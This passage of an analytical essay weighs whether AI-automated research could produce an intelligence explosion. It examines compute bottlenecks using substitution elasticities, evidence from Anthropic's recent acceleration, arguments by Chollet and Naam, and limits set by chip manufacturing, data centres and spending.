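Here *F* is the total research input, which replaces the number of researchers in the growth equation. *K* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is the number of researchers, human or AI, and *γ* is the weight given to computing power. The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *σ* is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits *F*, however much the other grows.

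With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes

$$F = \frac{1}{0.5/L + 0.5/K}$$

If *K* stays at 1, the term 0.5/*L* shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, and *F* approaches 1/0.5 = 2. Even an unlimited number of researchers can therefore at most double the research input. The table compares this case with two higher elasticities.

| Number of researchers, with *K* = 1 | *F* if *σ* = 0.5 | *F* if *σ* = 1 | *F* if *σ* = 2 |
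|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.3 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

The three columns barely differ when the number of researchers doubles but differ enormously when it grows a hundredfold, so early experience with AI researchers would be little help in finding the ceiling.

Under the growth equation, with *λ* at 0.6, doubling the research input makes progress 52% faster. If *σ* is 0.5, even unlimited researchers could add no more than this, and progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that when *σ* is below 1 and hardware is fixed, an explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could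 then cause an explosion without AI.

The limit can still be high. If computing power had a weight of 5% instead of 50%, unlimited researchers could raise the research input twentyfold, which would allow a large burst of progress before the shortage of computing power took effect.

An elasticity of exactly 1 gives the *Cobb–Douglas* function, in which there is no ceiling but extra researchers count for less. Suppose labour has a 70% share:

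$$F = L^{0.7}K^{0.3}$$

With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 7% less time than the last if the whole exponent on research input applies to labour. If only 70% of it does, labour's exponent is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. This is less than *β*, so each doubling takes about 6% longer than the last. Labour's share would have to be above 83% for doublings to keep getting shorter.

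A higher return to research could also restore the possibility of an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of this return between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Multiplying these by a labour share of 70% gives a range of 0.84 to 1.33, which spans the threshold of 1. More detailed models don't necessarily settle the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines how AI labour replaces human labour task by task but leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

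### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by buying far more computation per employee, that would suggest the two inputs are easy to substitute for each other.

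The baseline model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that researchers can readily replace computing power. A second model gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The models give different results because the baseline measures raw computation, while the other measures how many experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models. Suppose computation becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by buying 100 times as much per employee. Computation per employee has risen by the square of the price change, so the elasticity by the baseline measure is 2. Now suppose the company's largest models also take 100 times as much computation to train. It can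 run only as many full-scale experiments per employee as it could at the start, even though each now costs 10 times as much relative to wages, so the elasticity by the second measure is 0.

The right answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models, and the spending data don't show whether they do. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The newer estimate for the same company and year puts experiments at nine times the final training runs. The error would matter little if the true ratio were constant. If it changed over time, both results could be wrong, especially the second, because assuming a constant ratio means assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changes.

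The baseline result is also sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold. In theory this makes an explosion implausible, but the practical ceiling would be very high, because with equal weights unlimited researchers could still raise the research input more than 300-fold.

### Getting more from each experiment

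Researchers can stretch a fixed supply of computing power by running smaller experiments. If a training run at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicted the full-scale result, a laboratory could run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-scale run. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether an intelligence explosion is possible, because it raises the limit on progress without removing it. To remove the limit, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller experiments.

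Some improvements may also not show up in small models. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimated that training efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold at the frontier. A laboratory that tested everything on small models could have missed much of this progress. However, the difference may partly arise because researchers expected more computing power every year, and so had good reason to look for methods that worked best on large computers. With fixed hardware, they might have looked for different methods.

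Choosing experiments better would also help. If one tested idea in ten works, and AI can select ideas so that half of them work, the same computers produce five times as many successes. Once every tested idea works, AI could gain only by finding ideas with larger effects.

The third reply is that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu give the example of AlphaEvolve, whose discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. Larger gains would let a laboratory train a model of a given ability on fewer chips and so test more ideas at that level. But they wouldn't increase the number of full-scale experiments, because testing a method on the largest model takes about as much hardware as training that model, however efficient the software is.

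### What happened at Anthropic

METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, and Mowshowitz reports that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. This is evidence against an immediate compute shortage, but it doesn't show that AI researchers can manage without more compute, since Anthropic could have been adding compute for experiments all along.

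Tadepalli argues that it had a strong incentive to do so, because more productive researchers have more ideas to test. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

If AI doubles what researchers can do and their computers stay the same, progress becomes 46% faster. If the laboratory also doubles its computing power for experiments, progress becomes twice as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect on this model's scale. METR guessed that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. Counting only labour's 55% of that would lower AI's share to 44%, and the extra computers would account for most of the rest.

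This lower figure assumes that Anthropic expanded its research computing in proportion to its researchers' productivity. If chips were too scarce or expensive for that, AI contributed more than the figure implies. Either way, Anthropic could buy more hardware, so its experience is a poor guide to a system whose hardware is fixed.

Kwa guesses that research and development as a whole would double in speed if each researcher became about 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's model gives almost exactly the same speedup for a 3.5-fold increase in labour.

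### Chollet's argument from the environment

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible because intelligence depends on its surroundings. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet describes the brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and says that the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does. On this view, improving only the brain would soon stop helping. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expected intelligence to keep increasing as civilisation and AI advanced, but only linearly.

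Chollet also appealed to the *No Free Lunch theorem*, under which no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theorem concerns random problems, on which nothing can outperform brute-force search. Real problems have patterns that a clever system can learn, so the theorem doesn't rule out general intelligence.

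The best answer to the rest of the argument is that different minds can achieve very different things in the same surroundings. A chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't become an engineer. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky observes that humans already have almost supernatural power over their environment from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the civilisation of 2017 would have looked magical to people in 1517.

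The second comparison partly supports Chollet's view. People had much the same brains in both years, so the difference came from accumulated knowledge and tools. But the comparison also shows how far an environment can change, and an AI system could build some of those tools itself.

Mathematics provides a more recent test. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes an essay in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in the field, in 88 hours. Mathematicians had access to the same literature and much the same computers, so their surroundings can't have been all that was holding them back. Such progress is hard to reconcile with slow, linear improvement.

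Yet the same systems are much weaker at other tasks. Patel himself says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do the job of his video editor. Reed's narrower version of Chollet's argument fits this unevenness better. *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) argues that a system can learn to solve problems only if it has a source of them, and that the only source broad enough for general superintelligence is slow, expensive work in the real world.

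A system that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait three years to find out what a drug does to patients over three years. It can run many trials at once, or learn to predict the outcome from earlier signs, but somebody has to check those predictions against a full-length trial. Reed's argument therefore gives little reason to expect slow progress in mathematics or software, where checking can be quick, but more reason to expect a delay between the arrival of a system that is superhuman at AI research and one that is superhuman at everything.

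### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist Ramez Naam makes a more quantitative case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He estimates that the feedback loop in AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He disputes a sudden runaway but still expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology.

In Smith's summary, Naam's reasons are that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, that each increase in its ability should speed up research by less than the last, and that keeping up the pace will take exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

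That last reason no longer holds up well. Less than six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it might soon reach the level it calls dramatic acceleration.

The faster progress may have another explanation. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's similar jump in late 2025 may have come from the same change, made later. If so, the pace increased once, and a feedback loop isn't needed to explain it. METR had access to internal evidence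 that outsiders lack, but it called its estimate of AI's contribution very uncertain.

Naam's point about short tasks is stronger. Huxiu's Chinese article *递归自我改进* ("Recursive self-improvement", 2026) reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of proposed code changes involved little human interaction. But such figures go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

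Patel offers the strongest reason to think that this limitation won't last. AI has improved fastest where it can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and he argues that AI research allows both. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. One of his critics, Cindy Wu, replies that the hard part is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't exploit. Patel answers that a real advance usually shows up on many measures at once. The transformer, for example, was designed for translation but also proved good at predicting text and generating images. A system that exploited one measure would be less likely to improve on all the others.

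A shortage of good data could also tie progress to the outside world. Patel and a student at Princeton compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in predicting text than better model designs did. But most of the improvement in data came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do this work, so AI could automate it. Cunningham and colleagues agree that AI could help supply data for later stages of training, but they think filtering is probably a one-time gain.

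Naam's estimate of a 5- to 10-fold gap looks too pessimistic, though the evidence is weak. His chart of the loop's strength links to a model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the estimated gain is 9% per point on the capabilities index. That is below the 15% threshold by a factor of only about 1.7. If AI has doubled engineers' output rather than quadrupled it, the factor is about 3.4. The gap can also shrink. If the gain per point doubled every year, even a fivefold gap would close in less than two and a half years. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

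Smith's argument about resources doesn't depend on this figure. He reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress cost more. A system could overcome these rising costs only by becoming much more efficient or obtaining more resources.

### Chips, factories and money

The supply of computing power is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited researchers raise the research input to twice the computing power, so the research input would then grow as fast as the supply of chips. A shortage of computing power in this sense wouldn't stop progress, but would make its speed depend on how quickly factories produce chips.

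AI has begun to help design chips. Huxiu reports that, according to OpenAI, AI-assisted design has improved chips by up to about 14% on a combined measure of power use, performance and area. If all of that became extra computation, it would equal about six weeks of growth in computation at the current rate. Repeated improvements of this size would matter more, but each new chip has to be manufactured before it can help design the next.

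Suppose designing a chip takes twelve months, and making and installing it takes another six. If AI cuts the design time to a week, the cycle falls from eighteen months to just over six. Even instant design would then save only one more week. Ord's argument about generation times in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* implies that an improvement loop that depends on making new chips can't reach infinity in a finite time while manufacturing takes months, although it could still grow very quickly.

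More chips also need data centres and electricity, and factories and power stations usually take years to build. Technical skill can't remove every cause of delay, since a system might design a better data centre but fail to persuade local people to accept it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancelled projects over the previous three years were worth $85 billion.

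Robots could take over some of the physical work. Huxiu describes a system called JARVIS that completed the full cycle of work on a 60-hertz filter by itself. In the first round it reached 50.6 decibels of attenuation, enough to reduce a signal's amplitude about 340-fold. This is a physical result, but a small one compared with building a power station. A robot workforce would also need its own factories, so at first it would add to the demand for construction.

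A system could instead earn the money to buy what it can't build. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help train better models. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop is already operating within AI companies, whose revenue has grown about threefold a year. But outside investors still supply most of what the companies spend, so the loop depends on investors' expectations as well as on revenue from the models. Managers also decide how to spend the money, so people keep control of this condition.

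Even a system that controlled its own earnings would eventually be limited by the size of the economy. If annual spending started at $100 billion and tripled every year, it would reach $8.1 trillion after four years and about $73 trillion after six, more than half of what the world now produces in a year. Growth in AI spending would have to slow well before then, unless AI had already made the rest of the economy grow much faster.
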